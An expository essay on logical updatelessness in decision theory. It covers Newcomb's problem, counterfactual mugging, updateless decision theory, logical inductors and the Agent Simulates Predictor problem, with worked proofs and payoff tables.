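# Logical updatelessness: whether a decision agent should act on proofs about its opponent's behaviour

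## Programs, proofs and policies chosen in advance

Logical updatelessness is the proposal in decision theory that an agent that has proved what its opponent will do should sometimes still follow the plan it would have made before it found the proof. Supporters argue that the opponent may have picked its move by working out how the agent would use that proof. The more obvious approach is to take the opponent's move as given and look for the best reply, since no evidence is stronger than a proof.

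People hardly ever prove what other people will do, but a deterministic program's output follows from its code and input. Anyone with the code and enough computing time can therefore find out what the program will do by running it or reasoning about it. Two programs that have each other's code can both try this.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) showed how this changes a decision in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, each of which knows that the other is identical. If both cooperate they get 2 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Neither program's move causes the other's. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, counts only what an action brings about, so it treats the other program's move as fixed. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating has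 an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has one of 2p + 1, so defecting looks better whatever p is. But identical programs must make the same move, so both defect and get 1 each, when cooperating would have given them 2 each.

The copies need not be perfect. Suppose the opponent makes the same move as the program 90 percent of the time, whichever move that is. Programs that cooperate then average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and programs that defect average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Many decision theorists still defend defection here, arguing that the program's move does not affect the opponent's. Soares and Fallenstein reply that causal reasoning leaves out a real logical constraint, and that such constraints arise wherever others act on knowledge of how an agent decides.

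### Logical and empirical facts

When an agent proves something about a program, it learns a logical fact, a truth fixed by logic and mathematics alone. Other examples are the millionth digit of pi and the output of a given program on a given input. How a coin landed is an empirical fact, which somebody has to observe. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the difference in the survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) with an idealised video game player called Alexei. He may be unsure which game he is playing, which is an empirical matter, but for any given game he knows exactly which button presses lead to which results.

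Standard Bayesian theory makes every agent like Alexei in this respect. It gives each logical truth probability 1, so an agent that knows a program's code is already certain of its output, however long the program would take to run. Under this assumption, called logical omniscience, the question about proofs cannot arise. Let φ be the statement that the opponent will cooperate, and suppose φ follows from the opponent's code. A Bayesian agent that knows the code has P(φ) = 1 from the start. Conditioning on φ changes none of its probabilities, and conditioning on "not φ" would require dividing by zero. The agent has always known φ, so it makes no sense to ask what it would have planned before knowing it.

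### Newcomb's problem

The dispute over what an agent should take as given predates this work on programs. Its classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor studies an agent and sets out two boxes, one clear and one opaque. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the agent chooses between these two options.

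The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already settled. Whether or not the million is there, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking only the opaque box is based on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability p, agents that take one box average p × $1,000,000, and agents that take both average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Taking one box therefore has the higher average once p exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory, which scores an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it will take that action, recommends taking one.

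With a human agent the predictor sounds like magic. With a program it could be another program that holds a copy of the code.

### Updating, and choosing a policy instead

In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what the opaque box contains when it chooses. *Counterfactual Mugging*, published by Vladimir Nesov in March 2009, introduced a harder case in which the agent chooses after learning that it has lost a coin toss. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. (Nesov's version has a $10,000 prize and swaps heads and tails.) The coin has landed heads, the predictor asks for the money, and the two will never meet again.

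Paying now looks absurd, since the agent loses $100 and gets nothing for it. Before the toss the sums came out differently:

- An agent committed to paying expects 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450.
- An agent that will refuse expects $0.

So an agent that heard of the game in advance would want to bind itself to pay. Nesov suggests it could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses. The agent in his problem first hears of the game after the toss, when it is too late to bind itself, so whether it pays the $100 depends only on how it makes decisions. Nesov ends by asking whether giving up the money for a purely counterfactual gain is an example of winning, and people still disagree about that.

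Updating means treating a learned fact as settled and choosing the best action given that fact. An agent that updates on heads keeps its $100. A policy is a rule for what to do in response to each thing the agent might learn, such as "pay if asked". An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the fact, so it pays even though no contract forces it to.

In August 2009 Wei Dai turned this into a general procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent is a program S that has its own source code and takes an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. An updating agent would use X to rule out possible worlds and then pick the best action for the rest. Dai's program instead works out what would follow, across all the worlds its preferences cover, if S returned Y on input X. The consequences include what happens wherever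 S or an equivalent program is run, including in a predictor's model of the agent. Dai applied the procedure to Nesov's game with a starting balance of $100 and an accurate predictor. Paying left the agent with $0 on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing.

This first version still picked its output one input at a time. Dai amended it in 2010 so that the program chooses a whole policy at once, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the amended version as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the program computes

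EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E runs over the ways the world might go, M(f, E) is the probability the program gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the value of E. None of this depends on the input. The program finds the mapping f\* with the highest score, and only then looks at its input X and returns f\*(X). The theory now goes by the name updateless decision theory, or UDT. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits it to Dai and Nesov jointly.

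Despite the name, an updateless agent can use what it learns, because its policy can respond to information in any way. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn one by one and must give the probability that the next one is red, for a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy is to report the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated at every draw would report the same numbers. The two ways of choosing agree in most problems, but they differ when somebody's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not arise.

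That doesn't require an uncanny predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. That policy loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Alice therefore does better by hiding even her low cards, and according to *Embedded Agency* her game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

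### Uncertainty about logic

UDT needs probabilities for logical facts. To score a policy, the program has to judge what other programs will do if it follows that policy, and it can't compute everything. Dai said that nobody knew how to assign these probabilities, and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply them.

Such a subroutine would describe logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a logical fact that the agent has not yet worked out. Critch (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrates it with the chance that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. A reasonable first guess is 10 percent. With some thought it might fall to 1 percent, and a finished calculation brings it to 0. The estimate changes because the agent has computed for longer, without any new observation or any change in the outside world.

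The best-developed method for assigning such numbers is the logical inductor, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in its October 2016 newsletter (MIRI 2016). This algorithm assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them as it computes longer. It works like a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the inductor's probability. A proof-searching process keeps releasing new theorems, and simple trading programs buy and sell shares. The inductor sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If a fast program could exploit a pattern forever, the prices must eventually reflect it. If the late digits of pi have no pattern to find, as seems to be the case, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near ten cents. The prices become fully consistent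 with one another only in the limit, and at any earlier point some may conflict.

Proofs about programs that themselves search for proofs raise a further difficulty, and the key result here is Löb's theorem, from 1955. Take a formal system strong enough for arithmetic and write □P for "the system proves P". If the system proves that a proof of P would imply P, then the system proves P. In symbols:

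□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") only for those statements P that it can prove anyway. This limit applies even to a sound system, for which □P → P is true for every P.

### Where the term comes from

Demski and Garrabrant define logical updatelessness as the open problem of combining UDT, which they place in a "very nice but very Bayesian world", with "the much less Bayesian world of logical uncertainty". An agent that solved it would be updateless about logical facts as well as empirical ones, so it would treat a proof about its opponent the way UDT treats the coin in Nesov's game.

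The problem is older than the name. In September 2009, six months after his first post, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev published Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute what the predictor has predicted. A post of March 2012 put the general question in its title, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*

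The phrase "logical updatelessness" came into use around the time of the logical inductor. *Universal Inductors*, a post of autumn 2016, tried to build a "logically updateless version" of UDT from a variant of the inductor that assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why this failed. The inductor favours strings that short programs can print. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer program. A powerful universal inductor therefore favours the true digits before it is given any axioms of arithmetic, and an agent built on it cannot be unsure of them. The post concludes that uncertainty about which axioms hold is mostly a distraction, and it gives the name "logical updatelessness" to updatelessness about computations.

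Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (April 2017) describes a problem in which an agent that uses an ordinary logical inductor does poorly. The agent can take 5 or 10, and it knows a bit b that a much more powerful predictor does not. If b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had b been 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1. Garrabrant's agent almost always takes the 10, because when b is 0 there is no bonus to win, and when b is 1 it has no control over what it would have done had b been 0. Before it learned b, it might have wanted to commit to taking the 5 when b is 0.

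A Bayesian agent could fix this by choosing a policy using its prior, the probabilities it held before it learned b. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor's beliefs do not have that form, and it has no such prior to use. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017), Demski offered a partial workaround, which he called "a dirty trick". The agent stops the inductor early, chooses a policy using the inductor's rough probabilities, and lets the policy use the results of a longer run. The post *Two Types of Updatelessness* (February 2018) raised the more basic puzzle of what updatelessness should mean under logical uncertainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that follow one of several versions of UDT would keep their own properties over time.

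## How a proof about an opponent can leave an agent worse off

### The number game

In 2011 Slepnev described a game in which the better predictor earns less money. Soares and Fallenstein retell it with a human playing against an agent that runs UDT and can simulate the human completely. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

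The human doesn't know the details of UDT but has heard that it predicts very well. The human reasons that 9 is a safe number to write because the agent will foresee it and write 1. The agent does simulate the human, proves that the human's number is 9, and writes 1.

The table gives some of the possible payoffs, with the human's first.

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 5 | Agent writes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
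| **Human writes 1** | $1, $1 | $1, $5 | $1, $9 |
| **Human writes 5** | $5, $1 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| **Human writes 9** | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Once the agent has proved that the human writes 9, only the bottom row matters. Of the eleven numbers the agent could write, only 1 earns it anything. The proof is valid, its conclusion is true, and 1 is the agent's best reply.

The trouble is that the human chose 9 because of how this kind of agent replies. An agent that always makes the best reply will answer 5 with 5, 7 with 3 and 9 with 1, which in effect lets the human choose how to split the $10. The human takes as much as possible while leaving the agent a reason to play along. (Against a 10 the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so the human can't count on it to write 0.)

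If the agent still simulates the human but writes 5 whatever it finds, and the human knows this, then the human's best number is 5 and the agent gets $5 instead of $1. This works only if the human's choice depends on the agent's policy, which is itself disputed. A human who had heard only that the agent predicts well might still write 9, and both would get nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage", and they find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent. The rules of the game don't favour either side, because any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing their own number alone. The human has the advantage because the agent treats the human's number as fixed and chooses its own to suit. The human could get the same result against an ordinary opponent by writing 9, showing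 it and leaving the room.

The online post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* limits the players to the numbers 0 to 3, and only the choice between 1 and 2 matters. If both players write 1, they get $1 each. If one writes 1 and the other writes 2, they get $1 and $2 respectively, and if both write 2, they get nothing. Readers pointed out that this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who knows that the other will write 2 does best to write 1. They thought it was closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One reader recalled that God would lose at Chicken, since a driver who commits to going straight leaves an all-knowing opponent no choice but to swerve. Another said that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver, to which someone replied that a rock has no preferences and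 so can't win anything.

The human knows how the agent would reply to each number, while the agent knows which number the human wrote. This difference answers one objection in that discussion, which was that the human also predicts the agent perfectly, so being the better predictor can't be why the agent loses.

Writing the higher number can be better for the human even if the agent is sometimes wrong. In the smaller game, suppose the agent foresees the human's number with probability p. Writing 2 earns $2 when the agent is right and nothing when it is wrong, an average of 2p dollars. Writing 1 always earns $1, so writing 2 is better when p exceeds one half. In the full game, suppose the human is choosing between 5 and 9, and the agent expects the other number when it is wrong. Writing 9 earns 9p dollars on average and writing 5 always earns $5, so 9 is better when the agent is right more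 than 5/9 of the time, or about 56 percent.

### An agent that decides by searching for proofs

To make the argument exact, one needs an agent whose reasoning is fully specified. Soares and Fallenstein describe one that they call proof-based UDT. Let A() be the agent's program, and let U() be a program that computes the payoff. U() describes the whole situation, including any copies or models of the agent that it contains. The agent then chooses as follows:

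1. It lists the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best payoff, it goes through its policies one by one. For each policy π it looks for a proof of "if A() = π, then U() equals this payoff".
3. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. If no policy has one, it moves on to the next payoff.
4. If it reaches the end of the list without finding anything, it adopts a default policy.

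The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Nobody has to tell the agent where in the world its decision matters, because any proof about U() has to cover every place where A() or an equivalent program occurs.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher who can predict the agent's behaviour is considering whether to release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent first looks for a policy that provably costs it nothing. It rejects paying, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed, and chooses to refuse, because the researcher will foresee the refusal and not release the virus.

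The method can go wrong because "if A() = π, then…" is automatically true when A() is not π. If PA proves that a program will not choose π, it also proves that choosing π leads to the best payoff, or to any other. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs Low, where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure may pick Med as the best policy for that program, because PA proves that the program never outputs Med and therefore that "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3".

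An agent that runs the procedure on itself avoids this trap. If it adopted π because it had proved that it does not adopt π, PA would have proved something false. As an explicit safeguard, the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. Taking the action would make the proven statement false, so a sound proof system (one that proves only true statements) cannot contain such a proof. In ordinary Newcomb's problem, this agent proves that taking one box gives $1,000,000 and that taking both gives $1,000, and it takes one box.

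No real computer could run either procedure, because both require determining whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein intend theirs as a definition of the best policy, but warn that it may fail when other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor, from April 2010, is a problem of this kind. In the comments on Slepnev's post about it, *Example decision theory problem*, Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed prisoner's dilemmas with a similar difficulty. The problem has the boxes and payoffs of Newcomb's problem, but the predictor has less computing power than the agent. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute, rather than a detailed simulation. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor fully.

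In Drescher's argument, the agent simulates the predictor to find out what it predicted. That prediction then has probability 1 whichever action the agent considers. The contents of the opaque box therefore look the same to the agent whatever it does, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate the predictor, so it can follow the same reasoning. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent learns from its simulation that the box is empty, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. It would do better with a decision theory that took one box here, provided the predictor could work that out.

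To one reader the story seemed to contradict itself, because the predictor foresees what the agent does while the agent treats the prediction as independent of its choice. Slepnev had already given a formal version in which the two fit together. His agent generates every proof up to a length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. His predictor goes only up to a much smaller length N, but has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor can reason like this:

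- The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box holds some amount X. It will therefore also find proofs that one box gives X and that both boxes give X + $1,000.
- If the agent took one box anyway, it must have found another proof, according to which one box gives more than X + $1,000.
- Since it really took one box, its proof system would then have proved two different payoffs for what it did, which would make the system inconsistent. The extra axiom rules this out.

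So the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, and it is right.

### Swapping the axioms and the computing power

An agent running proof-based UDT gets $1,000,000 in one case and $1,000 in another, and comparing the two shows why. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the original idea to Jessica Taylor, presents both cases with idealised devices that no computer could match. The cases are easier to follow in a version that only limits the length of some of the proofs.

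Both cases use two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and proves that PA is sound. One side of the game searches PA for proofs of any length, and the other searches ZFC for proofs up to some large length N. Below, A() = 1 means the agent takes one box, A() = 2 means it takes both, and □P means "PA proves P".

The two cases share a lemma. If a program A() provably stops within a set number of steps, then ZFC has a short proof of

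A() = 1 ↔ □(A() = 1)

and likewise for A() = 2. From right to left, this holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, so whatever PA proves about the program is true. From left to right, it holds because the program's run is finite. If the program does return 1, PA can prove this by writing out the run step by step.

In **Agent Trusts Predictor**, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the predictor searches all PA proofs. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. If it finds a proof that the agent takes both, or no proof either way, it leaves the box empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions gives $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

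1. The agent's search has a limit, so the lemma applies to the agent. The box is full exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. By the lemma, PA proves this exactly when the agent does take one box. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the prediction is correct.
2. It follows, in ZFC, that taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000.
3. The agent starts by looking for $1,001,000. Suppose it found a proof that taking both boxes gives this amount. It would take both, and ZFC could prove that it did by tracing its run. ZFC would then prove that the payoff was $1,001,000 and also, by step 2, that it was $1,000. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof. The same argument excludes a proof that one box gives $1,001,000 or that both boxes give $1,000,000.
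4. The agent moves on to $1,000,000, finds the proof from step 2, and takes one box.
5. PA can also trace this run, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and it fills the opaque box. The agent gets $1,000,000.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent and the predictor swap proof searches, so the agent searches all PA proofs and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N. Their rules are otherwise the same.

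1. This time the predictor's search has a limit, so the lemma applies to the predictor. If it fills the box, PA proves that it does, and if it leaves the box empty, PA proves that. The agent will find this proof in either case. ZFC can establish all this without settling what the predictor does.
2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000. This is the first payoff on the agent's list, so the agent takes both. (Could it find a misleading proof that one box gives $1,001,000 as well? PA also proves that one box gives $1,000,000, so together these would prove that the agent does not take one box. Since PA is sound, that would be true, and the agent would still take both.)
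3. Suppose the box is empty. PA then proves that taking both gives $1,000 and taking one gives $0. There is no proof of anything higher, because the agent would act on it and so make PA unsound. The agent reaches $1,000 on its list and takes both.
4. The agent takes both boxes either way, and ZFC has a short proof of this. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent finds a proof that the box is empty, takes both, and gets $1,000.

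The second predictor could never carry out the agent's search, which has no limit, but it only needs to establish that the agent will find out whether the box is full and will take the same action either way.

| | Agent's method | Predictor's method | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent Trusts Predictor** | ZFC, length up to N | PA, any length | one box | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent Simulates Predictor** | PA, any length | ZFC, length up to N | both boxes | $1,000 |

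In the first case, the agent can prove that the prediction will match its choice, but it can't work out what the prediction is before choosing. In the second case, its extra computing power lets it work out the prediction, but it can't prove that the prediction will match its choice. The agent loses $999,000 by using this more specific fact about what the prediction is.

The idealised version shows that the result doesn't depend on the length limit. In it, the side that uses ZFC has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, and so whether a statement has a proof of any length. PA gains as extra axioms all true statements of the form "every number n passes this test", where a finite calculation can check each n. One such statement is that no number encodes a proof of some given sentence. The extended PA can therefore prove what a program with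 a halting oracle will do, including when the program fails to find a proof. ZFC still proves that the extended system is sound, so a version of the lemma holds, and both cases have the same outcomes as before.

### Is taking both boxes a mistake here?

A reader of the finite version objected that the agent in the second case may be right to take both boxes. The agent's proofs are in PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. As far as the agent can prove, the predictor's axioms might be faulty and its prediction worthless. The box would then be empty for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice, and giving up $1,000 would gain the agent nothing.

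The same reader still found the result worrying. PA proves that taking one box gives $0, which counts against taking one box, but not that it gives $1,000,000. If PA could show that the predictor is reliable, it could conclude from the empty box that the agent takes both. Both statements about taking one box would then follow, since anything follows from a false assumption. The reader would have been less troubled if PA had proved both statements or neither.

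I think this is the better part of the comment.

The agent's doubt about ZFC explains why it takes both boxes, but ZFC is consistent as far as anyone knows, and the predictor predicts correctly. An agent would get $1,000,000 if it took one box and the predictor could prove that it would. Drescher's informal argument doesn't depend on that doubt.

Giving the agent an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent doesn't solve the problem. A reader of Slepnev's post, who thought the predictor's extra axiom might be an unfair advantage, noted that if each side's system had such an axiom about the other, both would be inconsistent. Call the systems S and T. If S contained a contradiction, T could verify the contradiction and prove that S is inconsistent. T also has an axiom that S is consistent, so T would contain a contradiction too. S can prove all this, and it has an axiom that T is consistent,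 so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. If neither side has the axiom, the predictor can't prove what the agent will do.

### Older results on harmful information

Game theorists have long known that information can hurt the player who has it. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) give the example of games where moving first is an advantage and seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. The number game fits this description, except that one player learns the other's move by simulation rather than by seeing it.

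The result is familiar enough to be a student exercise. In the lecture notes *Bayesian Games*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) ask for a game in which a player would do worse if he knew what his opponent knows. In one such game, Bob looks after two safes. A coin toss decides which safe will hold Ann's money, and Ann knows which one. She can invest, or she can keep most of her money at home and get 1 for certain. If she invests and Bob is honest, both get 2. If Bob robs the right safe, he gets 3 and she gets 0. If he robs the wrong one, he loses 10 and she still gets 0. When Ann stays at home, Bob faces the same choices for a tenth of the stakes.

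If Bob doesn't know which safe holds the money, robbery is too risky, so he is honest. Ann invests, and he gets 2. If he does know, robbing the right safe always pays him more than honesty. Ann foresees this and stays at home, so he gets only 0.3. Robbery is his best action given what he knows, just as 1 is the agent's best number.

Bob would benefit from the knowledge if Ann didn't know he had it, because she would invest and he would get 3. Neyman (1991) similarly argues in *The positive value of information* that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. When he places both situations inside one larger game and improves only one player's information, that player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium. The number game supports this, since the human writes 9 only because they have heard about the agent's powers.

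Being better informed than a rival can be a disadvantage for another reason. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study two players who each decide whether to invest. Investing pays v if both invest and v − 1 if only one does, and staying out pays 0. Suppose v is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. One player knows v exactly. The other gets only a good or bad signal, which is always bad when v is −1, always good when v is 2, and equally likely to be either when v is 0.75. In the only equilibrium, the informed player invests when v is 0.75 or 2, and the other invests on a good signal. They earn the same when v is −1 or 2. When v is 0.75, the informed player averages 0.25 and the other averages 0.375, because the informed player sometimes invests alone.

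Awaya and Krishna distinguish this from harmful information because they compare two players with each other, rather than the same player with and without a piece of information. It also resembles the number game less closely, since their informed player suffers from not knowing what the rival will do, whereas Slepnev's agent knows exactly.

Thomas Schelling comes closer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he observes that a threat is useless if it cannot reach its target. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo holds a prisoner and has no reason to torture him until the man's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo then threatens torture unless she sleeps with him. By making herself available to hear the threat, she has given him a reason to make it. Schelling adds that someone who doesn't know his threat can't get through may make it anyway and then have to carry it out,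 which harms both sides. Soldiers facing a riot should therefore make it clear that no messages are reaching them.

Schelling also works through a game in which a player does better by giving up the power to respond. Row chooses between top and bottom after seeing Column choose left or right. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
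| **Row plays top** | 5, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 0, 4 | 1, 5 |

Row's best reply to left is top, and its best reply to right is bottom. Column therefore gets 3 by playing left or 5 by playing right, so it plays right and Row gets 1. Now suppose Row irrevocably hands its move to a third party whose own rewards make top the better choice whatever Column does. Column then gets 3 by playing left or 2 by playing right, so it plays left. Row gets 5 and, after paying the third party's reward of 2, keeps 3 instead of 1.

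The agent in Drescher's problem has no third party to hand its move to, and it can't make itself unaware of the proof. As Schelling says of human players, nobody can convincingly commit to forgetting something. One reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N would get it only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could prove this but, under the existing versions of the theory, could not act on it. Finding the long proof does no harm, because the agent loses money only by using it and could in principle ignore it.

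## The case for choosing a policy before using the proof

The reader who asked Slepnev about long proofs also suggested how an agent might ignore them. If a proof could use its own length as a premise, the agent could prove that acting on any long proof brings at most $1,000, and it would then act on a short proof worth $1,000,000. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that did this automatically, but that his own formalisation didn't.

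Defenders of logical updatelessness want to get the same result by having the agent choose a policy first. The agent may still search for proofs, store them and act on them. But it judges policies by the probabilities it had before it found a proof, and then does whatever the best policy prescribes for an agent that has found that proof.

In the number game, for example, the agent could simulate the human and write 10 minus the human's number if that number is 5 or less, and 5 otherwise. If the human writes 3, the agent uses its proof to write 7 and gets $7. If the human writes 9, both get nothing. A human who knows this rule does best by writing 5, so each player gets $5.

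In symbols, let x be the opponent's move, a the agent's action and u(a, x) the agent's payoff. An agent that updates proves what x is and picks the a with the highest u(a, x). An updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest

Σ_x P(x | π) · u(π(x), x)

where P(x | π) is the probability, before any proof, that the opponent does x if the agent follows π. If these probabilities are the same for every policy, the agent can maximise each term of the sum separately, which gives the best reply to every x. The two methods can then disagree only about moves that had no chance of happening. They come apart when the opponent's move varies with the policy, as in the number game.

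Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory prompted Dai's work on UDT, argued in 2024 that updateless agents are not afraid of information. In his view such an agent "should never need to remain ignorant of anything", because it reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. He allows one exception, for an opponent that punishes the agent merely for having learned something, and he expects such an opponent to end up worse off for doing so.

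An agent that chooses its policy first does not need to avoid calculation, though some descriptions of the position suggest that it does. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a post of September 2013, the right decision theory "should refuse to calculate certain things". Yet in the same passage the agent does calculate a digit of pi when someone offers it a simple bet on that digit. If the bet is $100 at even odds on whether the digit is odd, guessing earns nothing on average and calculating earns a sure $100. If a predictor has used the same digit as the coin in a counterfactual mugging, the agent should pay, and one policy can include both responses.

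### A digit of pi as a coin

Nesov's logical version of his problem uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor announces that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. Had the digit been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid the $100 in the even case. Before calculating the digit, an agent that thinks odd and even equally likely expects 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 from a policy of paying, and nothing from refusing. A coin toss with the same stakes gives the same figures. Anyone who would pay after the toss but not after the calculation therefore needs a reason for treating the two cases differently.

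It can also be hard to distinguish empirical ignorance from logical ignorance. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagined an empirical fact locked in a safe whose combination the agent can find by solving a mathematical problem. The agent's ignorance of that fact is empirical, but it can learn the fact by calculating.

One possible reason to treat the coin and the digit differently is that the coin could have landed the other way, while the digit could only be 8. It is then unclear what the predictor should examine when deciding whether to reward the agent. Nesov considers the next digit, which is 5, and an agent whose program hands over $100 only if the digit is odd. A predictor that simply ran this program would see it pay and would reward the agent, even though the agent refuses whenever the digit is even. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*,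 the predictor first edits the program, replacing the test for whether the digit is odd with the answer "no". The edited program doesn't pay, so the agent gets no reward. Nesov argues that imagining a different coin toss involves the same kind of edit, because it replaces what the agent knows about the coin.

A commenter replaced the digit with the number 0 and asked what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer in either case, and that the predictor's answer depends on how somebody wrote it. Nesov thought the two cases differed only in degree. The agent's knowledge of the 10,000th digit is separate from most of its other knowledge, so it is easy to locate and change, while the knowledge that a small number is odd or even affects much more.

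The commenter also suggested a version that avoids the difficulty. In it, the predictor works out what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, which only requires running the agent on that input. But an agent that checks the digit will discover that the message is false.

For agents that do check, the discussion of the 2012 post produced another rule. When the digit is odd, "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because they start from a false assumption. The predictor should go by whichever has the shorter proof. If the digit is hard to compute, a proof based on how the agent decides will be shorter than one that depends on the digit's true value. Someone objected that this penalises the agent if the digit can be computed quickly. The reply was that a logical fact works as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple statements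 about the agent, so 1 = 1 would not work, and nobody would have agreed in advance to pay if it were true.

A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* turns this into a small formal model. The agent searches short proofs, the predictor searches medium-length proofs and can fully simulate the agent, and only a long proof can prove how the coin lands. For each action, the agent adds up the payoffs it can prove for the coin's two possible outcomes.

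1. Paying scores −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900, and the agent can find a short proof of this.
2. Refusing could beat that only with a score of $10,000. For that, the predictor would need a proof that the agent pays if the coin goes against it.
3. If the agent refuses, the predictor can also prove that it refuses. The two proofs together would settle the coin with a medium-length proof, which the model rules out.
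4. So the agent pays.

The commenter saw a serious flaw in this result. The agent can't prove that the coin is hard, so it can't rule out that the predictor will settle the coin and reward agents that refuse. It pays because it can't work out what refusing would lead to. Demski answered that an agent might reasonably guess that a coin is hard, from experience or from the assumptions used in cryptography. Such a guess seems enough for an agent that works with probabilities, but the proof-searching agent can't use it.

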